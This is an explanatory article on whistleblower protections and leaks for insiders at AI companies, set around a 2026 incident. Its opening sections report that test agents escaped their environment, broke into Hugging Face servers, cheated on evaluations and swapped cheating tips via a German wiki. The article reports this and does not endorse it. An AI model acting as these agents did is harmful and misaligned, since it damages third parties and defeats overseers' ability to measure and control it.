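# Legal channels and unauthorized leaks for exposing safety failures at AI companies

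## Safety failures, insiders and the ways information leaves an AI company

When something goes wrong at an AI company, the people who work there usually find out first. They can raise the problem with their managers, report it to a public authority, discuss it publicly, or leak company documents. Some of these choices are legally protected, while others can get an insider fired or sued, and lawyers, legislators and AI researchers disagree about which ones the law should protect. The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when several companies admitted that models they were testing had broken into other people's computers.

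### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models worked as agents, programs that pursue long tasks with little human help, in a test environment without direct internet access. They got out and looked for material that would help them cheat on the test. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into parts of OpenAI's own network.

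Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and gave the first public notice in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. The company described an attack by autonomous AI agents, wrote that it had told law enforcement, and admitted that it did not know whose model was driving them. Its chief executive had suspected a leading AI lab, according to a later post of his included in Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI did not know that the agents were its own. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI staff to the agents. They connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, and the company acknowledged its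 responsibility on July 21.

In its first admission, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, but gave no date for the discovery. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cited people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI had noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew of it. OpenAI confirmed the delay in a technical report on August 26. Its summary of that report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team had seen an agent use an improvised message board and had seen agents reach the internet. Axios reported that a monitoring tool had also raised an alarm on June 27, and that the staff on call had decided the test could continue.

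On September 29, The New York Times published *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Its reporters had seen emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the break-in, warning that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives ignored the warnings.

Hugging Face could see an attack on its own servers, but not who had launched it or who at OpenAI had noticed the early signs and let them pass. Those facts were in OpenAI's logs and inboxes, and they became public over about ten weeks, partly because the company published them and partly because people talked. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the late May sighting itself, since it is among the most damaging facts in the record. By then, however, fifteen state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its files, in a letter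 from the office of the Iowa Attorney General (2026).

OpenAI had been less open about another incident. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reported that a swarm of the company's agents spent roughly two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki to swap tips on cheating in evaluations. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, and independent researchers later reconstructed what had happened from the wiki's pages. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published a story with comments from unnamed employees, who had known for weeks and described pressure from executives to keep quiet. The company then denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which, by Nolan's account, was not quite what the employees had alleged.

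Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Pat Ryan, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask about similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. On September 2, Casar (2026) complained in a second letter that OpenAI had not released its incident logs. The same day, Casar (2026) sent a similar complaint to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which had disclosed three incidents of its own but had not told him how often its internal models had acted outside their containers in the past year.

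Anthropic's case also shows that insiders can't report a failure if nobody has looked at the evidence of it. The company says its earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. It began reviewing its test transcripts only on July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) warns that when companies study the effects of their own technology, an information gap can open between the people with the data and everyone else. It cites a 2024 index on which major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks, and it lists whistleblower protection among the remedies.

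### What an insider may see

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor, or outside evaluator with non-public knowledge of an AI company's work. An outside evaluator is a person or organization that tests a company's models or investigates its incidents without being its employee. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to study the Hugging Face break-in, but it limited their study to roughly the week of the breach and gave them only a few days in its offices. Their access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion," the AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan, and they had reason to stay on good terms with the company.

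The failures that such people come across fall into roughly five kinds, and a surprising amount of it is legal.

A company might break a safety commitment, such as a public promise to finish certain tests before a launch. Most such promises are voluntary. Breaking one is illegal only if a statute has made it binding, as California's SB 53 does for the largest developers' published safety frameworks, or if the promise deceived customers or investors.

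A company may misreport an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The July tests show how easily this could happen. OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the right answers by cheating, and that its grading software did not check how they had got them. A company that published the raw scores from such tests would overstate its models' skill, and only somebody who had read the transcripts would know. An honest mistake of this sort is unlikely to be an offense, but a deliberate misstatement to investors or a government may well be.

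An AI company may keep an incident to itself. Nolan reported that no American law required OpenAI to disclose events like the one on the German wiki. The position in Europe is unclear. Nolan describes a duty under the EU's AI Act to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two for the worst, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the deadlines in the EU code that OpenAI signed do not cover this kind of event. The European Commission received a report on the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when.

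Weak security and a hidden incident often come to light together. Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the company told its staff and board that April but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had stolen no customer or partner data and seemed to have no ties to a government. Employees, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, raised concerns about the company's security. Poor security is seldom illegal by itself, but it can be when it exposes other people. The attorneys general told OpenAI that the Hugging Face incident may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes.

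A dangerous release is the hardest kind of safety failure to judge because, before the release, there is no victim and probably no broken rule, and well-informed colleagues disagree about the risk. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can release some of their unreleased models safely. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Anthropic responded that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

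American whistleblower laws for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that it is unclear whether these laws would have protected an employee who spotted the danger in the Hugging Face case beforehand and told a government body. A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Retaliation is punishment for any disclosure, including dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or the loss of company shares.

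### Five routes

An insider who decides to act has five main routes. The table puts them in order of how far the information travels.

| Route | Who receives the information | Who decides what becomes public | Can the insider take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | A manager, hotline, safety committee or board | The company | Largely, though a written record remains |
| Official channel | A regulator, attorney general, law enforcement agency or legislature | The public body, within its secrecy rules | No, but it may stay confidential |
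| Public statement without documents | Everyone, directly or through a reporter | The speaker, or the reporter if the speaker stays anonymous | No, though the speaker can correct it |
| Selected documents to a journalist | A reporter and editors | The insider picks what to hand over, and editors pick what to print | No, though unprinted pages can stay private |
| Mass leak | A newsroom, a website or anyone with a copy | Whoever holds a copy | No |

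The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives used an internal channel. According to The New York Times, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the matter ended there. In August, the attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all concerns, complaints and recommendations about safeguards in model testing, so a warning that had no effect in the spring could be used as evidence by the autumn.

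Public bodies have powers that reporters lack, such as the subpoena that Alabama's attorney general served on OpenAI in August. The fifteen attorneys general also demanded that no one at the company suffer for protected whistleblowing. But officials have to learn of a problem before they can use their powers. The letter from the Iowa Attorney General's office relies on public reporting, including what four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices had told the press, so in this case officials acted because someone had already gone to a journalist.

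A public disclosure gives information to the press or the public, with or without legal protection, and it need not involve any documents. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn about advanced AI. The people who spoke to Mills did so anonymously. Such a statement is easy to deny, and it can be costly even when it reveals no secret. Sayidali and colleagues write that one of the thirteen, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares because he would not sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. This kind of contract forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that uses only public information. The company backed down after press coverage. A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is narrower and forbids sharing confidential information.

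Documents limit what a company can deny. Once reporters had seen the emails, OpenAI could dispute the merit of the warnings but hardly that its employees had sent them. But an insider who hands over documents loses control over what is published. Editors may redact details that could hurt someone, or print a passage the source would have left out.

In a mass leak, the leaker passes on a large body of documents without selecting them one by one. At an AI company, these could include files like the July transcripts, which contain live passwords and record agents working out attacks on software flaws that no vendor had yet fixed. METR and Redwood Research could study about 1,300 of these transcripts under agreed terms. If someone had posted the same files online in mid-July, anyone could have copied the attacks.

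### Whistleblowers and leakers

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it. A leaker passes on confidential information without permission and outside any protected route. The categories overlap because the first depends on what a person reveals and why, while the second depends on how the information gets out. The two employees who emailed their executives blew the whistle without leaking anything. An engineer who gives a gossip site a confidential launch date is only a leaker. The employees who told Reuters about the German wiki seem to be both, since they described a hidden safety incident, presumably without permission. A whistleblower can also become a leaker by sending a file to an attorney general and then, a few days later, to a newspaper.

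Employers and employees tend to describe the same conduct differently. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" over sensitive information when it fired the three in October 2026, while one of them said they were fired for putting safety first.

### Where opinion divides

There are four main views on what an insider should do. Supporters of official channels want insiders to take their evidence to a public body that can investigate, and want the law to protect everyone who does. Others defend a right to go public, at least when those channels have failed or the danger is urgent. A more radical view holds that an insider may leak without permission, and sometimes break the law, when the public badly needs to know and cannot find out through any permitted route. Defenders of confidentiality argue that companies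 need secrecy to keep dangerous technology secure and to let their staff speak frankly, so insiders should raise concerns inside the company or through legal channels, without taking documents.

Part of the disagreement is about facts. Nobody has good figures on which routes get failures fixed, and the events of summer 2026 can be interpreted in more than one way. Internal warnings did not prevent the break-in, and press reports led to admissions from OpenAI, but admitting a problem does not fix it. How much harm leaks do is also partly a factual question, and the answer probably differs between a leak of three emails and a leak of a whole server.

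The other two disputes among the four camps are about law and fairness. The first is over which documents, if any, an insider may take. A warning without documents is weak, but the documents usually belong to the company and may contain trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The second is over how a court should treat someone who broke the rules and turned out to be right. Some would allow a public-interest defense, which lets a court excuse an unlawful disclosure because its value to the public outweighs its harm. Others fear that every leaker would claim it.

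## The case for official channels, and what American law protects

Supporters of official channels argue that a regulator or prosecutor can follow up a tip with a subpoena. OpenAI could decline to answer letters from two members of Congress, but a subpoena is much harder to ignore, and an insider can tell investigators what to ask for. If someone had told a state attorney general about the monitoring alarm of June 27, the office could have asked for one log and the names of the staff on call, instead of everything the company had.

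Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, has worked on whistleblower laws for decades. In a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases, he said that whistleblowers are one of the best ways for Congress to keep up with AI, and that too many people in the industry feel unable to speak. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, adds that the government has few other ways to learn of safety failures. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) lists alternatives such as safety tests before release, outside audits and incident reports, and notes that the United States had mostly not required them.

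They also point to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets and has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. That is good evidence that confidential reporting can work. But the SEC has a large enforcement staff and extensive rules, and it pays informants a share of the fines, while an AI engineer worried about a dangerous model has no equivalent agency to call and no prospect of a reward.

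Confidential reporting also limits how many people see dangerous information. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could hire a rival's employee to get the rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A public warning about a dangerous capability might also help someone reproduce it. Reporting to one government office avoids most of these risks, provided the office can keep the information confidential.

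Official channels appeal to insiders mostly for legal reasons. A reporter can hide a source's name but can't get a fired source's job back, whereas a court can if a statute covers what the source did.

The weak point of official channels is how the government receives reports. LawAI wanted Congress to set up a hotline or name an office to take AI warnings, and suggested the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. The leading federal bill would protect people who report to the government, but it wouldn't create such an office, so a warning about a model could reach an official who doesn't know what to do with it.

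No general federal statute currently protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has legislated industry by industry, often after a disaster. Federal law protects a railroad worker who reports a hazardous condition, even if nobody has broken a rule, but it doesn't protect an AI engineer who does the same. State courts sometimes protect employees fired for reasons that violate clear public policy, but LawAI notes that even a lawyer has trouble predicting when they will.

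### California

Most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, so the statute that matters to most insiders is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry. They may report to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of a law or regulation. The employer may not adopt a policy that stops such reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for lost pay and other damages, and the employer may owe a civil penalty of up to $10,000. If the employer punishes the employee within 90 days of the report, another state law, SB 497, requires the court to presume retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

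The statute does not cover conduct that is dangerous but legal. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own tests show that a new model, with a little coaxing, can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, misdescribes the test results in public, and releases the model. After a disaster, a creative prosecutor might find a crime in this, but an employee who told the government beforehand would risk a court later deciding that no law applied. They compare this uncertainty to the early days of Napster, a file-sharing service that started in 1999, when nobody was sure whether it was legal. The courts took years to settle the question for Napster and its successors.

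SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was supposed to close this gap for AI. Its whistleblower rules apply to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The report must concern either a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Such a danger can be reported even if the company has broken no law. Violations include a large developer's breach of its published safety framework and a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

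To meet the "catastrophic" standard, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe there is a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

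Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal process for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses. Employees who face retaliation can ask a court to stop it while their case is pending, and can recover legal fees if they win. From 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the reports that come in, which should give the first real figures on how often AI insiders use this route.

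Critics of SB 53 object to its eligibility rules as well as its threshold. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The version of the bill that LawAI described in early 2025 would have protected employees and contractors of frontier developers generally. The law as passed protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers a member of the safety team, but it may not cover an engineer who builds the training software and happens to find the same problem, and it does not cover contractors.

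The threshold fell from more than 100 casualties in the early bill to more than 50, but it remains very high. LawAI gives the example of a model that is extremely good at helping terrorists build conventional explosives. That would not qualify however many people it killed, because conventional explosives are not on the list. The Hugging Face break-in does fit the list, but it killed nobody and did far less than a billion dollars of damage, so a warning from an OpenAI employee who had foreseen exactly what happened would probably not have met the threshold.

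Section 1102.5 fills part of this gap. SB 53 is a state law, so any California employee who reports that a company has broken it is reporting a violation of law and can rely on the older statute, whether or not the employee works on safety. SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee therefore matters most when a company's conduct is dangerous but legal.

### New York and Illinois

New York has a better statute for AI insiders, although legislators did not write it with AI in mind. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law covers employees, former employees and individual contractors in any industry. It protects them when they report something the employer does that they reasonably believe violates the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." The statute does not require a minimum number of deaths or limit the danger to certain weapons.

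Employees may report to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes Congress, courts, regulators and law enforcement agencies. They must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body. The law waives this step in some situations, including when the danger is imminent and serious, when the employee reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence, or when the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. A court can order reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and can add punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously. The employee has two years to sue.

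Sayidali and colleagues write that states mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking, with New York as the exception. LawAI notes that Illinois also protects any employee in the state who discloses a substantial and specific danger in good faith. Neither law protects an engineer who has never worked outside San Francisco, so two people on the same team with the same evidence can have quite different rights because one works from the New York office.

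### Securities law, and what a stock market listing changes

Federal securities laws protect people who report fraud on investors. This protection can indirectly cover reports about AI safety, because a company that lies about its safety record while raising money may be defrauding its investors.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Section 806 protects employees of companies with publicly traded securities who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a violation of an SEC rule. They can report to a federal agency, to Congress or to a supervisor. An employee who faces retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can move the case to a federal court if the department has not decided it within 180 days. An employee who wins gets reinstatement, back pay with interest, and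 legal costs.

The early history of this section is a warning to anyone drafting a law for AI. Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who had written the section, protested in 2010 that the Labor Department was reading it too narrowly, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the federal bill of that name. The department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary instead of the listed parent. Congress amended the law to include subsidiaries. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended it to employees of a listed company's private contractors. A private AI company could be such a contractor, but a claim by its employee would probably have little chance unless the fraud was on the listed customer's shareholders.

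The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more generous to the people it covers, since it doubles their back pay and lets them go straight to federal court. It also applies to private companies. But it defines a whistleblower as someone who reports a securities violation to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, said it had fired him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior management. Because he had not told the SEC, the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank did not protect him.

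The ruling gives AI staff an incentive to go to the SEC before raising a concern with a manager, even though telling the manager first seems more responsible. If an employee of a private AI company suspects it of misleading its investors and tells a manager, Dodd-Frank does not protect them from being fired for it unless they have already written to the SEC. At a company listed on a stock market, Sarbanes-Oxley protects the internal report as well. A listed company also makes more statements that could be false, because it describes its risks to investors in regular filings, and it may be misleading shareholders if it plays down a serious security failure there. Researchers at Google and Meta, which have been listed for years, already have protection under both laws. Neither law helps an employee report a danger that the company has described honestly.

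SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The wording of a contract can be enough to violate the rule, even if the SEC finds no employee whom it actually stopped from reporting. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023, Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI insiders invoked the rule in 2024 when they complained to the SEC about the company's exit agreements. But the rule covers only communication with the SEC. A contract that discouraged an employee from calling the FBI about a dangerous model would violate the rule only if it also discouraged calls to the SEC.

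### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced a bill to fill these gaps in May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Coons's office, the sponsors were responding to severance and non-disclosure agreements that discourage AI workers from talking to the federal government. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (AWPA) would let current and former employees and independent contractors report three kinds of problem, needing only a reasonable belief that the problem existed.

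- A violation of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI.
- A failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
- A security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. This needs no danger to the public at all. The worries that OpenAI employees raised about the company's security after the 2023 break-in to its staff forum would be a natural fit.

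They could take these to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company who supervises them or has authority to fix the problem. The list does not include journalists, outside researchers, or watchdog groups. Bullock and Arnold defend this limit as a way to stop disgruntled employees from handing technical secrets to competitors.

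The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which has protected federal employees for decades, so judges would have precedents to draw on. In a 2010 case about Teresa Chambers, a chief of the US Park Police who had talked to a newspaper about understaffing, the appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. Sayidali and colleagues stress that courts have not required a catastrophe. Bullock and Arnold expect that fears of highly speculative future harms would still go unprotected. Both are probably right, and the second point matters for AI. A test result showing that a model can break into hospital networks is specific, but a researcher's 10% estimate that next year's model will deceive its makers may not be, even though the researcher might consider it the bigger problem.

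Gitau and colleagues, writing for the think tank CARMA and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, object most strongly to the words before that phrase, "failure to appropriately respond." No federal whistleblower law has ever used those words, and the bill does not define them. They argue that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, while the company could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defense. The company in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, for example, could cite its flimsy safeguards.

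The double burden may be lighter than they fear, since the bill protects reports of conduct that the employee *reasonably believes* to be a violation, and a belief can be reasonable without being provable. The timing looks like a worse problem. An employee who discovers a danger and tells a manager the next day is reporting it before the company has had any chance to respond. Read literally, the bill would protect only a second warning, made after the company had ignored the first. It's hard to believe the sponsors intended this, and deleting five words would fix it.

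The rest of the AWPA is more favorable to employees. In January 2026, as Sayidali and colleagues recount, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company denied any connection and said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and courts will struggle to tell in many retaliation cases. The AWPA takes its rules on the burden of proof from an aviation safety law. The employee has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, meaning it played some part, even alongside other reasons. The employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

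An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights, and no employer could force the dispute into arbitration, where a hired decision-maker replaces the judge and the public usually learns nothing. The employee would first file a complaint with the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days.

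The bill's deadlines could mislead employees. It allows lawsuits up to six years after the retaliation in some cases, but only by someone who has already complained to the Labor Department, and the aviation law whose procedures it uses gives people just 90 days to complain. Unless Congress clarifies this, an employee who waits a year to complain may be unable to sue.

### Proposed amendments

Gitau and colleagues support the bill and propose about a dozen changes. Three of these writers also co-wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues, so the two pieces should count as one opinion.

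The simplest change to the bill is to strike "failure to appropriately respond" and protect reports of the danger itself. A second change would protect reports that a company has broken a state AI law, such as SB 53, and reports to state regulators and attorneys general. The bill already lists "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" as a recipient, which might cover state offices. It would still be sensible to name them, since state attorneys general led the pursuit of OpenAI over the summer. A third change would protect employees who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal, or who help a colleague report.

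The bill's bigger omission is outside evaluators. A researcher at a testing organization may see that an AI company has published only its flattering results, but the bill would not protect the researcher from retaliation by that company, because it covers only retaliation by an employer. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system or safety information under a written agreement.

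Gitau and colleagues would have the bill explicitly include equity in back pay, because courts have not settled whether back pay covers unvested shares. Anthropic engineers report median pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57% is equity. If a judge counted only the cash, doubling it would roughly replace an engineer's normal pay for the time out of work, with no added penalty for the company. Gitau and colleagues would also let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime for the managers responsible.

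For employees on work visas, losing a job can mean losing the right to stay in the country. Gitau and colleagues would treat it as retaliation if an employer withdrew a visa petition in response to a report, and would let the employee stay and work while the complaint is pending. They would also copy SB 497's 90-day presumption and allow early court orders to keep people in their jobs during a case. They would adopt a version of Rule 21F-17 so that an AI company could not use a contract to discourage reports to anyone designated to receive them under the bill. They would protect employees who go public, but only when other routes had failed or seemed futile, or when the danger was imminent and serious.

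Among these changes, prison terms and fines based on worldwide revenue would lose the bill some support. Bullock and Arnold present it as a law that only requires companies not to retaliate, and they think this helps explain why people who usually oppose AI regulation have been relaxed about AI whistleblower bills. Deleting the "respond" wording and covering evaluators would add little to an honest company's burden, and would do more than the criminal penalties to get warnings to the government.

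### Where the bills stand

None of this is law as of early December 2026. The AWPA went to the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day it was introduced, and PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*, showed no further action as of July 2026. But the bill has support. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, lists more than twenty organizations that signed a letter to the committee's chairman in its favor. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the House version.

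In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route by offering nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, though the 2025 bill already covers independent contractors. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the amendment was one of well over a hundred that senators submitted on June 24 and that the Senate "ordered to lie on the table." That phrase means the amendment is available for later, not that the Senate rejected it.

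The House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but a 50-46 vote in the Senate failed to bring that chamber's version to the floor, as POGO, a group that monitors government spending and misconduct, reported in September. Without a floor debate, the whistleblower text has to be added through a package of agreed additions or in the final negotiations between the two chambers. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported on November 17 that such a package existed and that Congress was expected to finish the bill before the session ended. Her article mentions a child-protection measure in the package but not the Grassley-Coons amendment. It is unclear whether the amendment will survive, but the outcome should be known within weeks. If it fails, the AWPA itself lapses when this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors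 will have to start again.

The third proposal has lost momentum. In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026) that included whistleblower protections. A discussion draft is a text released for comment before a bill is introduced. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, which could have put parts of SB 53 at risk. By August, one House Democrat was trying to respond to the Hugging Face break-in through a different bill, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on advanced AI as of December 4. They include Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act but not the Great American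 AI Act, and none of them would override stronger state laws.

### Thirty deaths and $200 million

Suppose a safety researcher at a large private AI company in San Francisco tests an agent that is about to go on sale. She concludes that it could attack hospital networks without human direction, and expects a single attack to kill 30 people and do $200 million in damage. No law forbids the release, and the company has made no false statements. She warns her manager, who adds a filter that she thinks any competent user could remove. She then writes confidentially to a federal law enforcement agency, and the company fires her.

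| Law | Does it protect her? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Probably not | She has no violation of law to report |
| SB 53 | No | The expected harm is below both thresholds |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Only if she works in New York | A substantial and specific danger is enough there, and she told her manager first |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | The company is private, and there is no fraud |
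| Dodd-Frank | No | There is no securities violation, and she did not go to the SEC |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No | It covers only communication with the SEC |
| AWPA, as introduced | Perhaps, if Congress passes it | The company will say that the filter was an appropriate response |
| AWPA, with the "respond" wording removed | Very likely, if Congress passes it | She reasonably believed in a substantial and specific danger |

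Small changes in the facts would determine whether the law protects her. SB 53 counts serious injuries together with deaths, so if she also expected 21 people to survive with serious injuries, the total would be 51 and the law would cover her, provided she thought to mention the injuries. If the company's published safety framework promised to hold back a model with this ability, releasing it would probably violate SB 53, and section 1102.5 would protect her if she reported that. If the framework were vaguer, she would have no such violation to report.

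She would also be safer if the company had lied to investors by telling them that the agent had passed its safety tests. She could then take the test results to the SEC as evidence of securities fraud, and Dodd-Frank and Rule 21F-17 would protect her, provided that she wrote to the SEC before the company fired her.

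## The case for a right to go public, and what European and British law protects

None of these American laws would protect the researcher if she took her test results to a newspaper. The AWPA wouldn't either, because the press isn't on its list of recipients. If the agency she writes to never answers, she has no protected options left, and the agent goes on sale anyway. Defenders of a right to go public want the law to protect her if she speaks out then, or sooner if waiting would be dangerous.

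### The Right to Warn letter

The best-known statement of this view is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on June 4, 2024. According to TIME, eleven of its thirteen signers were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, as did two who had left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

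The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and the weaknesses of their safeguards, but have only weak duties to tell governments and no duty to tell anyone else. Until governments oversee the companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Yet confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the company that may be causing the problem. The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

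1. They would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism of the company over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with financial benefits that an employee has already earned.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organization that has relevant expertise.
3. They would let current and former employees raise concerns with any of these bodies or with the public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stayed protected.
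4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth commitment is the most ambitious because it covers confidential information. The signers accepted that nobody should release it unnecessarily, and that employees should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go straight to the public.

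The letter does not settle whether employees may publish trade secrets. The third commitment excludes them, while the fourth does not mention them. A test result showing that a model can attack hospital networks is confidential, and the company would probably also call it a trade secret because its rivals would want it. An employee whose warnings had failed could publish the result under the fourth commitment, but the company could object under the third.

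The signers' condition for using channels first is closer to being met than it was in 2024. SB 53 provides an anonymous internal process at the largest developers and a state official to write to. But there is still no independent expert organization to take reports, and the law leaves out many insiders, so the signers could reasonably say the process is not yet adequate.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

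The letter followed a scandal at OpenAI. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on the agreement the company gave departing employees. According to the passage that Futurism quotes, it forbade them to criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. That was why Kokotajlo's refusal put nearly $2 million at risk.

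The agreement was especially effective because signers were forbidden to mention it. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing about safety had no concerns or had signed the agreement.

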